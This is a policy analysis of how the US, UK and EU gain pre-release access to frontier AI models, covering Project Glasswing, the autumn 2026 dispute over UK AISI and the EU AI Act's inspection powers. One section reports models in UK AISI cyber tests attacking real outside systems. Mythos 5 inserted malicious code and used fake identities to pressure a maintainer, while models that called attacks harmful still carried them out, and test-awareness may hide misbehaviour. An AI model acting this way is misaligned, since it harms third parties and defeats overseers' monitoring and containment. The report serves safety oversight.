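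The reviews will cover only closed models, according to a report by the news agency AFP in TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). AFP thought the likely reason was competition with China, whose developers release many open-weight models. Trump had said a week earlier that he did not want restrictions to leave the United States "second to China". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had made the same complaint when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Using its power therefore has a disadvantage for Washington, because delaying American companies helps their Chinese competitors.

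The exemption also matches what the government can control. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours of a letter, which no company can do with an open-weight model. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that the plan "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose closed models a foreign institute cannot test before release without their help.

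Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the third step of the argument is American policy; otherwise, that step depends on informal pressure, which is harder to prove.

### Why developers might want one main counterpart

Developers also have their own reason to put one government first. Suppose five institutes each want two weeks with a model before launch. If they take turns, they delay the release by ten weeks. If they all work at once, the company needs enough engineers to support five teams and may receive five different lists of demands. One government might want stricter refusals on cybersecurity, while another worries that such refusals would hinder its own defenders. The institutes would also duplicate much of each other's work,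 since a model's ability to write malicious code is the same in every country.

An American company that wants one main government counterpart will choose Washington, because only the federal government can clear a model for the American market or replace the rules of 50 states with a single national one. OpenAI has made this argument about the states, and one of its executives said in June 2026 that the company would push for compulsory evaluations in Washington, according to Just Security. The same reasoning counts against giving access to many foreign institutes.

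Institutes can reduce the duplication without shutting other governments out. According to NIST, the American institute planned under the 2024 memoranda to give its feedback "in close collaboration with" its British partner, so each company would hear from both governments together. Some duplication is also useful, because two institutes with different private tests are more likely to find a flaw than one, and a foreign government cannot rely on American results that it never sees.

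The wish to avoid duplication explains why a developer would limit the number of testers, but not which ones it would keep. A company that wanted a single tester and cared only about quality might well have picked the British institute, which has a much larger budget. Explaining why it would pick the American one requires taking Washington's power over the company into account.

### The promise to Britain

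Britain tried to get access through a promise from companies that no law backed. After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the government told the House of Commons that it had secured an agreement on "Government-led testing pre-deployment" and called this a "game changer", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called it a "landmark agreement" before a parliamentary committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, and confirmed that the government planned no AI bill in that session. Public accounts of the agreement were general, so people could disagree about what the companies had promised.

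Within months, Politico reported that developers had not provided most of the promised access. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed this in May 2024, in its last report before the general election. Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* says the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons.

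The committee did not know whether the reports were accurate, but wrote that if they were, the refusals "would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". It asked the government to say which models UK AISI had tested, what the institute had found and whether developers had refused to make changes. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the ministry did not reply when a journalist asked whether the institute had tested every model it was promised. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin linked the committee's concern to the institute's lack of power to compel developers.

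A year later, British politicians were still relying on public embarrassment. In August 2025, 60 of them signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025). They complained about missing safety information, not about the institute's access. But they could only ask the company to do better, whereas the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic took two models off the market the same day.

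The 2024 dispute supports the view that a developer's promise to a government is weak if the government has no power over the developer, but it does not show that American power was the cause. The United States had no access agreements until August, so the companies were not passing over Britain in favour of a formal deal with the Americans.

### Access without power

However, UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet about two months before Anthropic signed an agreement with the American institute, and Anthropic's Jack Clark wrote that the American work would "build on" that test. If access required power over the developer, the American institute should have received it first.

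By October 2025, UK AISI had tested over 30 models, some before release and all in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to Parallel Parliament. In 2026, UK AISI and the American government both tested Fable's safeguards before launch. Britain had this access even though it could not have taken Fable off the American market and had no federal contracts to offer.

Supporters of the view can still defend a weaker version, in which a government without power over the developer gets access for as long as Washington allows it. The British tests of 2024 fit this version, because the British and US governments had agreed that April to develop safety tests together, and Washington had little reason to object. If this version is right, even a skilled and friendly institute should lose its access when Washington objects. The June directive fits that prediction, since it cut off foreign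 nationals however good they were at testing. The request in autumn 2026 to hold new models back from UK AISI is a more direct test.

Even if the weaker version is right, it explains only who can stop access. It does not explain why Anthropic invited British testers, or why Japan and Canada, which are also American allies, had less access.

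## The view that security risks and rivalry keep the circle small

Developers may also stop at two or three governments because any tester can leak. On this view, Japan and Canada had less access than Britain because the developers already had capable testers and saw more danger than benefit in adding another. Rivalry between countries increases the danger, since a leak could let a hostile government use a powerful model.

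### What could leak

Testers usually work with an unreleased model over a network connection, while its trained parameters stay on the developer's servers. A thief who broke into a testing institute would therefore be more likely to steal access credentials than a copy of the model. The developer could cancel the credentials, but only after someone noticed the theft. The theft would be most harmful if the credentials were for a version with reduced safeguards, because the thief would have few filters to get past.

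Test results are sensitive too. The reports that UK AISI sent OpenAI in 2025 described ways around safeguards that OpenAI had not yet repaired, so a thief could have used the reports as instructions. Testers who see internal documents also learn trade secrets, such as how a company's misuse filters work. A company can repair a flaw after a leak, but it has no similar remedy once a competitor learns its trade secrets.

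### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic put this reasoning into practice on 7 April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, so an attacker using it would not have needed much skill to find them.

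Anthropic gave access for defensive use to organisations that maintain important software. It had 11 launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services and Cisco, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. All 11 are based in the United States, and none is a government body. More than 40 other organisations got access.

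Anthropic cited both security and rivalry. It wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology" and that attacks using AI could empower their adversaries. It said governments across the world had essential roles, but it offered help assessing the risks only to "local, state, and federal representatives" in the United States.

Some outsiders thought the restriction was justified, including the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But Sam Altman of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

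The restriction on Mythos failed on the first day, when a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to the model. They got in partly through one member's job at an Anthropic contractor and partly by guessing where the company had put the model. They were still using it two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks, according to the Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

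David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". He said a leak became more likely with each organisation Anthropic added. He also said that China must already have got in, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of the first breach.

Lindner's argument applies to government testers as well as companies. But the intruders got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, and Anthropic had also revealed the model's existence by leaving details in a publicly accessible database. Neither failure involved a government institute, so excluding institutes would not have prevented them.

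Anthropic extended the programme on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list, before getting access. Anthropic said later rounds would prioritise infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers.

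The US government had blocked, on national security grounds, at least some earlier attempts to widen the programme, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Quartz. Anthropic also held that it needed US clearance before giving any foreign government access. If so, a foreign government could meet every security requirement and still have to wait for US approval.

In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger scheme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

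### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a developer might decide when to stop adding testers. Suppose each tester independently has a 1% chance of leaking something serious about a model and a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in it. With *n* testers, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that at least one tester finds the flaw is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

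| Number of testers | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Percentage points the last tester adds to that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 51% | 21 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 66% | 15 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 83% | 7 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 97% | 1 |

Each added tester raises the risk of a leak by almost the same amount, but the benefit shrinks quickly because a later tester helps only if all the earlier ones have missed the flaw. The number of testers a developer should use depends on how bad a leak would be. If a leak does 20 times as much damage as a missed flaw, the developer should stop at two testers, and if it does ten times as much, at four.

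The result changes if the testers know different things. Suppose the flaw appears only when people write to the model in Korean, and nine testers who don't know the language each have a 2% chance of finding it. Together they have a 17% chance. A tenth tester who knows Korean and has a 30% chance raises the total to 42%, adding 25 points instead of one. The same would be true of an institute whose intelligence service had secret information about how a particular terrorist group works. But an institute that runs the same tests as the others may add nothing.

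A developer that follows this reasoning should choose a third tester that has what the first two lack. That might well favour an institute in Japan or South Korea over another English-speaking one.

Glasswing is hard to reconcile with the idea that the risk of leaks alone keeps other governments out. By June, Anthropic had given roughly 200 organisations access. If each had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would already be about 87%, and adding one institute would raise it by only about 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic could answer that the companies were worth the risk because they could repair software used by millions of people, whereas an institute would only write a report. It could also argue that a testing institute needs more than a company does, such as a version without the biology filters. Even so, a company that trusts 200 organisations with a dangerous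 model needs some further reason to refuse an allied government.

### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

The calculation leaves out the danger that a model may itself do harm during testing, as happened at UK AISI between 25 and 28 July 2026.

To compare two simulated networks, the institute ran seven models on them 122 times in all, with a hacking challenge to solve in each run. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff deliberately gave the models access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both settings were standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time.

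In ten of the runs, a model took actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

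On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. Live monitoring of the test could have caught the behaviour sooner, but the institute had none. Staff had also set up some runs wrongly, so the challenge appeared to the model to be unsolvable within the rules. The institute acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with older models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

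The institute and Anthropic then investigated the model's behaviour separately, sharing findings as they went. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the moment just before the attack in a simulation with no internet connection. The researchers edited the model's summary of its own work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four such edits, when asked, Mythos 5 usually responded that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue its task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

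They concluded that the evidence supported "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly convinces itself that its plan is safe. For example, it often took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

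Anthropic had reached a similar view in August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and several others to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Its later study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs.

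According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they do not agree on why newer models behave better. Newer models could be better trained, or they could be realising that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this awareness of being tested may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. If they are right, testers cannot rely on good behaviour in a simulation as evidence that a model is safe to connect to the internet.

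### What a trusted tester has to do

UK AISI could switch off the filters because it was, in its own words, "a trusted testing partner". It failed to contain the model, but nothing in its account of the incident suggests that it leaked a model or a company's secrets. Containing a model is a different skill from keeping secrets, and neither an alliance nor a security clearance guarantees that an institute has it.

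A developer that wants few testers can cite these mistakes. If an institute with UK AISI's staff and experience could make them, a new one with a dozen people could easily make worse ones.

But a small circle would not have prevented the incident, because UK AISI would have been part of that circle. Private testers had the same trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems, all during tests built by a single evaluation partner that had left the internet connected by mistake. Another outside tester reported similar behaviour on the same day as UK AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic admitted that it had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", in its own security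 drive that spring.

The danger in this incident came from testing with the filters off, which an institute may do before or after release. The incident was not strictly a failure of pre-release access, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier that month and selected organisations already had Mythos 5.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

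- **Isolation.** The test environment has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the partner checks this before every test.
- **Checks beforehand.** The partner has the model look for ways out of the environment under close human supervision. It also confirms that the model can solve the task within the rules.
- **Clear limits.** The prompt tells the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which the model may find to be false.
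- **Live monitoring.** A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model breaks the rules, the monitor alerts a person and ends the test.

These conditions make it harder for a new institute to join. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute needed about two months, and help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, to finish the first phase of its own security work and resume most of its tests. But a published list of conditions also gives excluded governments something to work towards. If an institute met all of them, a developer could no longer give poor containment as the reason for turning it down.

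Other governments are already learning how to do this. In November 2026, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests with reduced or disabled safeguards. It recommends credentials that expire quickly, rehearsed emergency shutdowns and tight limits on what a model can reach, and warns testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. UK AISI likewise wrote in its summary of the investigation that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected (AISI (2026)).

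### The cost of leaving countries out

Critics of a small circle reply that keeping a dangerous model secret also keeps excluded countries from learning about the dangers it reveals. Mythos Preview found flaws in software used worldwide. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. The restriction therefore gave defenders a limited head start, which excluded countries could use only indirectly.

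Countries without access still benefit indirectly. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. When Microsoft or Apple repairs its software, the update protects users in Jakarta as much as users in Texas once they install it. Anthropic says access to the model is no longer the main obstacle, because finding flaws is now easier than checking, reporting and repairing them.

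But nobody else will repair software that only one country uses, such as its tax system or power grid controls. Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. A hospital network in a country of ten million would struggle to compete for access on that measure. The EU is far larger, yet by early June it had made only limited progress in getting details of the flaws Mythos could reveal, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

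This reply is mainly an argument for defensive access. The case for testing access is different because a government whose citizens will use a model may want to know whether the model's safeguards work in their language, which it cannot learn from patched software.

### Secure remote access

Developers can reduce the risk from each tester instead of limiting the number of testers. They can keep the model on their own servers, give each tester credentials that soon expire, log every request and cut off the connection if something looks wrong. If such measures reduced the chance of a leak from each tester in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1%, ten testers with these measures would carry about the same total risk as one without them.

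A developer and its testers can similarly control who sees the results. When Anthropic and UK AISI investigated the July incident, they let a few researchers on each side read the full records of what the models had done, and a larger group read versions with the sensitive details removed. They also arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the records. An institute in Singapore or Canada could work under the same terms.

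However, remote access does not suit tests that use secret information, because a developer that logs every request can read the institute's questions. CAISI can have these tests run in classified American facilities. A foreign institute would need a similar arrangement in its own country, so the developer would have to trust it with more than remote access.

Remote access also does little to address concerns about rivalry. Expiring credentials and logs protect against theft and carelessness, but a hostile government could misuse what it learned from a properly run test. Better security at a Chinese institute will not reassure a developer that fears this from China. The developer has no such reason to refuse Japan, South Korea or Canada, where secure remote access would relieve much of the worry about leaks.

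## The United Kingdom: early access lost and regained in autumn 2026

In September 2026, UK AISI did not get early access to at least one major American model that it would normally have tested before release. That month the White House asked two developers to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The White House had dropped the request by 12 October. UK AISI's staff, budget and tests stayed much the same throughout, so if developers chose testers mainly for their skill, its access should not have changed.

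### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1, which allows more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to add American and foreign partners "as quickly as possible". The limit on who could use Mythos 5.1 after launch does not explain why UK AISI had no chance to test it beforehand.

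By 9 September the Financial Times had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision worried officials in Whitehall and at the institute. The Cabinet Office did not deny the report, and replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access, so that fact no longer depends on unnamed sources.

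Mythos 5.1 seems to be the first model Anthropic has not submitted to the UK AI Security Institute since the company began sharing its models regularly. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, but Anthropic had also released Claude 3 in March 2024 without giving the institute time to test it.

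UK AISI could still test Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but would have learned little about the model's hacking ability. When Fable's filters detect risky cyber work, they pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 therefore scores almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the model's system card (the developer's launch report on its tests and risks).

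Before launch, UK AISI also missed a chance to check Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. In Anthropic's simulation, the rate fell from roughly 80% of runs to about 30%, though the company cautioned that the simulation does not predict behaviour in the real world. Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during UK AISI's tests in July, and the institute knew that behaviour better than any other outside tester.

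British officials feared that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

### Did the July incident cause the omission?

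Anthropic may have left UK AISI out for security reasons. After the July incident, it paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, and it released Mythos 5.1 while the institute was still tightening its security. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", partly because of incidents in cyber tests.

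A pause on cyber tests would not have prevented UK AISI from testing the model's safeguards or its knowledge of biology. Anthropic did give other outside testers access. METR tested how well the model could do AI research, and two private firms, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, each sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests in search of jailbreaks. These tests carried less risk than letting a tester run Mythos 5.1 against a simulated network, so allowing them is consistent with a security motive. But neither Anthropic nor the British government has publicly given the July incident as the reason.

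OpenAI made the opposite choice the same week. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after UK AISI had tested it, although Astra had reached the "Critical" level on OpenAI's scale of cyber risk. OpenAI says a model at that level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An OpenAI model had also misbehaved in the July incident, though much less often than Mythos 5.

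UK AISI's test of Astra gave OpenAI a useful result, because OpenAI's own simulation of how people would use the model suggested that it was better behaved than the earlier Sol model. OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. UK AISI instead gave Astra difficult hacking challenges and found that it carried out "a range of malicious actions", including writing malicious code, Notebookcheck reported. In a fuller account on 28 September, the institute said that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software the targets rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

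UK AISI was therefore still producing findings that a leading developer thought worth publishing in the week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without it.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to questions from either outlet.

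A senior administration official, also unnamed, told Politico that the White House made the request to ensure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official also justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and claimed that the administration had followed the same policy for every new frontier model.

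Protecting American systems is a reasonable argument for delaying a wide release, because every new user might find and exploit a flaw before American defenders repair it. It is a weaker argument for delaying a British test, which would endanger those systems only if the institute leaked the model or the flaws it found, or if another test got out of control. The nationality of the companies isn't a security reason, because it would apply just as well to a model that couldn't hack anything.

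It is harder to establish which models the request kept from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed this when the article appeared. Stan wrote that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far", but named only Mythos 5.1 as withheld.

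| Model | Release date | Tested by UK AISI before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | The institute's director acknowledged it |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Findings available at launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports, unconfirmed by Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports, unconfirmed by OpenAI |

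It is also unclear whether the White House's request is why UK AISI didn't get early access to Mythos 5.1. Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the model's release, and public accounts don't give its date. Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government suggests that officials were already involved in deciding who could have the model. They may have asked Anthropic to leave UK AISI out, or Anthropic may have done so because it expected them to object.

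### Was this the policy for every new frontier model?

If the official meant that Britain always had to wait until a model was public, UK AISI's record contradicts the claim. The institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, well into President Trump's term. In April 2026 it published its tests of Mythos Preview, which was never generally available. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also includes the institute's results. The institute had results for Astra ready at launch. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes another British test from the spring, but that test is weaker evidence because the institute may have run it after the model's release.

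The official may have meant only that Americans go first, in which case Britain could still test a model before its release once American officials had finished. The public record does not rule this out, because neither government usually says when its testers started. But American and British testers both attacked Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch in June, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the British had to wait.

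Any such policy is also probably recent. The executive order of June 2026 likewise puts the US government ahead of other "trusted partners". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June after the government lifted its export controls, already said the company was coordinating with officials on access for foreign partners. Yet by 25 July UK AISI was running Mythos 5 with the hacking filters off. Either the US government had approved that test or it was not yet applying the rule for foreign partners to a testing institute.

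The practice the official described was therefore at most a few months old, and Britain seems to have been exempt for part of that time. The request looks more like a new restriction on UK AISI than a routine use of an old rule.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could now give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

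The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release. According to Stan, he said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep this access. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited King Charles's recent AI summit with bringing ministers and technology executives together. The American side made no comparable public statement about the reversal.

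It is unclear why the US government reversed its position. Lobbying has the most direct support as an explanation, though that support comes from the side that lobbied. UK AISI had also described its new security measures publicly on 1 October, which may have reassured American officials. The administration was also becoming stricter with developers in general, and on 9 October its new AI task force said that they must report security incidents involving their models. Because the administration was asking more of its own country's companies, it had less reason to object to testing by a friendly government. No official has publicly linked the reversal to UK AISI's publication or the task force's announcement.

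Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but did not promise that this would last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology," he told Bloomberg, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Washington had withdrawn an objection but had not given Britain a right to test anything, and a developer could still refuse.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, since 41 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement.

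### Has testing resumed?

By 25 November the AI Security Institute had not listed an evaluation of any model released after the reversal. It had published more work on existing models, including the study of Mythos 5 by Järviniemi and colleagues on 23 October. That study also covered Claude Opus 5.5, which the institute could have tested without special access because it had been on sale for a month by then.

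This silence is weak evidence that testing has not resumed, because the institute often publishes late. Its full account of Astra appeared 25 days after the release, and its joint report with the Americans on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took four weeks. Results for a model released in November might not appear until December or later, and some tests never become public.

The developers' system cards can settle the question sooner. Anthropic has since released a successor to the model that UK AISI did not get early (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). If the successor's card included British results from before the launch, that would be good evidence that Anthropic had resumed sharing. A card without them would be less conclusive, because a developer can leave out a tester's findings. Narayan's announcement establishes only that Washington now permits the tests.

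### What each explanation predicts

UK AISI lost early access while its testers were as good as before, which should not have happened if skill decided who got access. One could argue that the July incident exposed a real weakness and so damaged the institute's reputation, even though its staff were the same. This might explain Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI trusted the institute with Astra that same week. The incident also doesn't explain why the White House asked both companies to wait, since the official's stated reasons had nothing to do with the quality of British testing.

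Security and rivalry explain these events better. On that explanation, we would expect a developer to withdraw access after a tester makes a serious mistake, and a government worried about attacks to want its own systems repaired first. Anthropic's pause and the official's first reason fit those predictions. But if the aim was to secure American systems before Britain saw a model, the request should have stayed in place for each new model until officials had finished that work. Instead, Washington dropped it altogether after about two and a half weeks of publicity and lobbying.

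According to the argument from American power, even a skilled and friendly institute would lose access when Washington objected and could regain it when Washington relented. This is broadly what happened, and the White House did not need a law or a formal order. A request seems to have been enough for Anthropic, which had lost two models to an export-control directive in June. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, because there is no confirmed case of it withholding a model from the British.

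However, a simple version of this argument, that access goes only to governments with power over the developer, also fails here. Britain had no more power over Anthropic or OpenAI in October than in September. It got the request lifted by persuading the US government, the only one that did have such power. This suggests that a close relationship with Washington can help an institute more than any promise from a developer.

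## The European Union: a legal right to inspect models, and late access

The European Union, unlike Britain, has a law under which it can demand access to AI models. The AI Act lets the EU AI Office inspect general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and lets the European Commission fine a developer that refuses. Even so, the EU waited much longer than Britain for Mythos. UK AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement in April 2026, while the first EU body to use a Mythos model got access in September. The EU's powers began only on 2 August, so for most of that time it could request access but not require it.

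EU officials see access as an ordinary condition of doing business in Europe. In May Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told members of the European Parliament that from August Anthropic would have to answer to her office to operate in the EU. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that once the powers began "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). On this view, the EU should have access by right, as a food inspector does to a factory, without having to impress developers with its testers or stay on good terms with Washington.

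### The powers in the AI Act

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the EU can use in sequence, each more intrusive than the one before, with fines behind all of them:

| Article | What the EU can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand a developer's technical documents and other information | It needs them to check compliance |
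| 92 | Test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to the model and its source code | The documents were not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Make the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

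A systemic risk is a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. A fine of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Christoph says the maximum fine for refusing documents or access is 1%, but the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* lists those refusals under the same 3% limit as other breaches.

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out how an evaluation starts. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. It must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission then sends a request that gives the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Office's expert advisory panel can also prompt an evaluation by sending a formal alert about a risk.

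A more detailed regulation followed in July 2026 and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to a model's trained parameters and source code, and to the computers that run the model. The Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint seriously hinders the evaluation, which should rule out misuse filters that hide what a model can do.

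The Commission can also require the developer to turn off its logging when needed to keep the evaluation confidential, so that the company cannot read the testers' questions. These powers legally entitle the Commission to deeper access than any voluntary agreement is known to have given CAISI or UK AISI.

The rules on outside experts may be harder to satisfy. Before appointing a person or firm as an expert, the Commission must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in at least the past 12 months. This protects the evaluation's independence, but the private testers with the most experience of unreleased models often gained that experience by working with developers. Christoph also notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess these models.

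### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its chapter on safety and security (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the French company Mistral have signed the Code, while Meta had not by May 2026. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have a strong reason to sign because EU regulators will presume that a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act.

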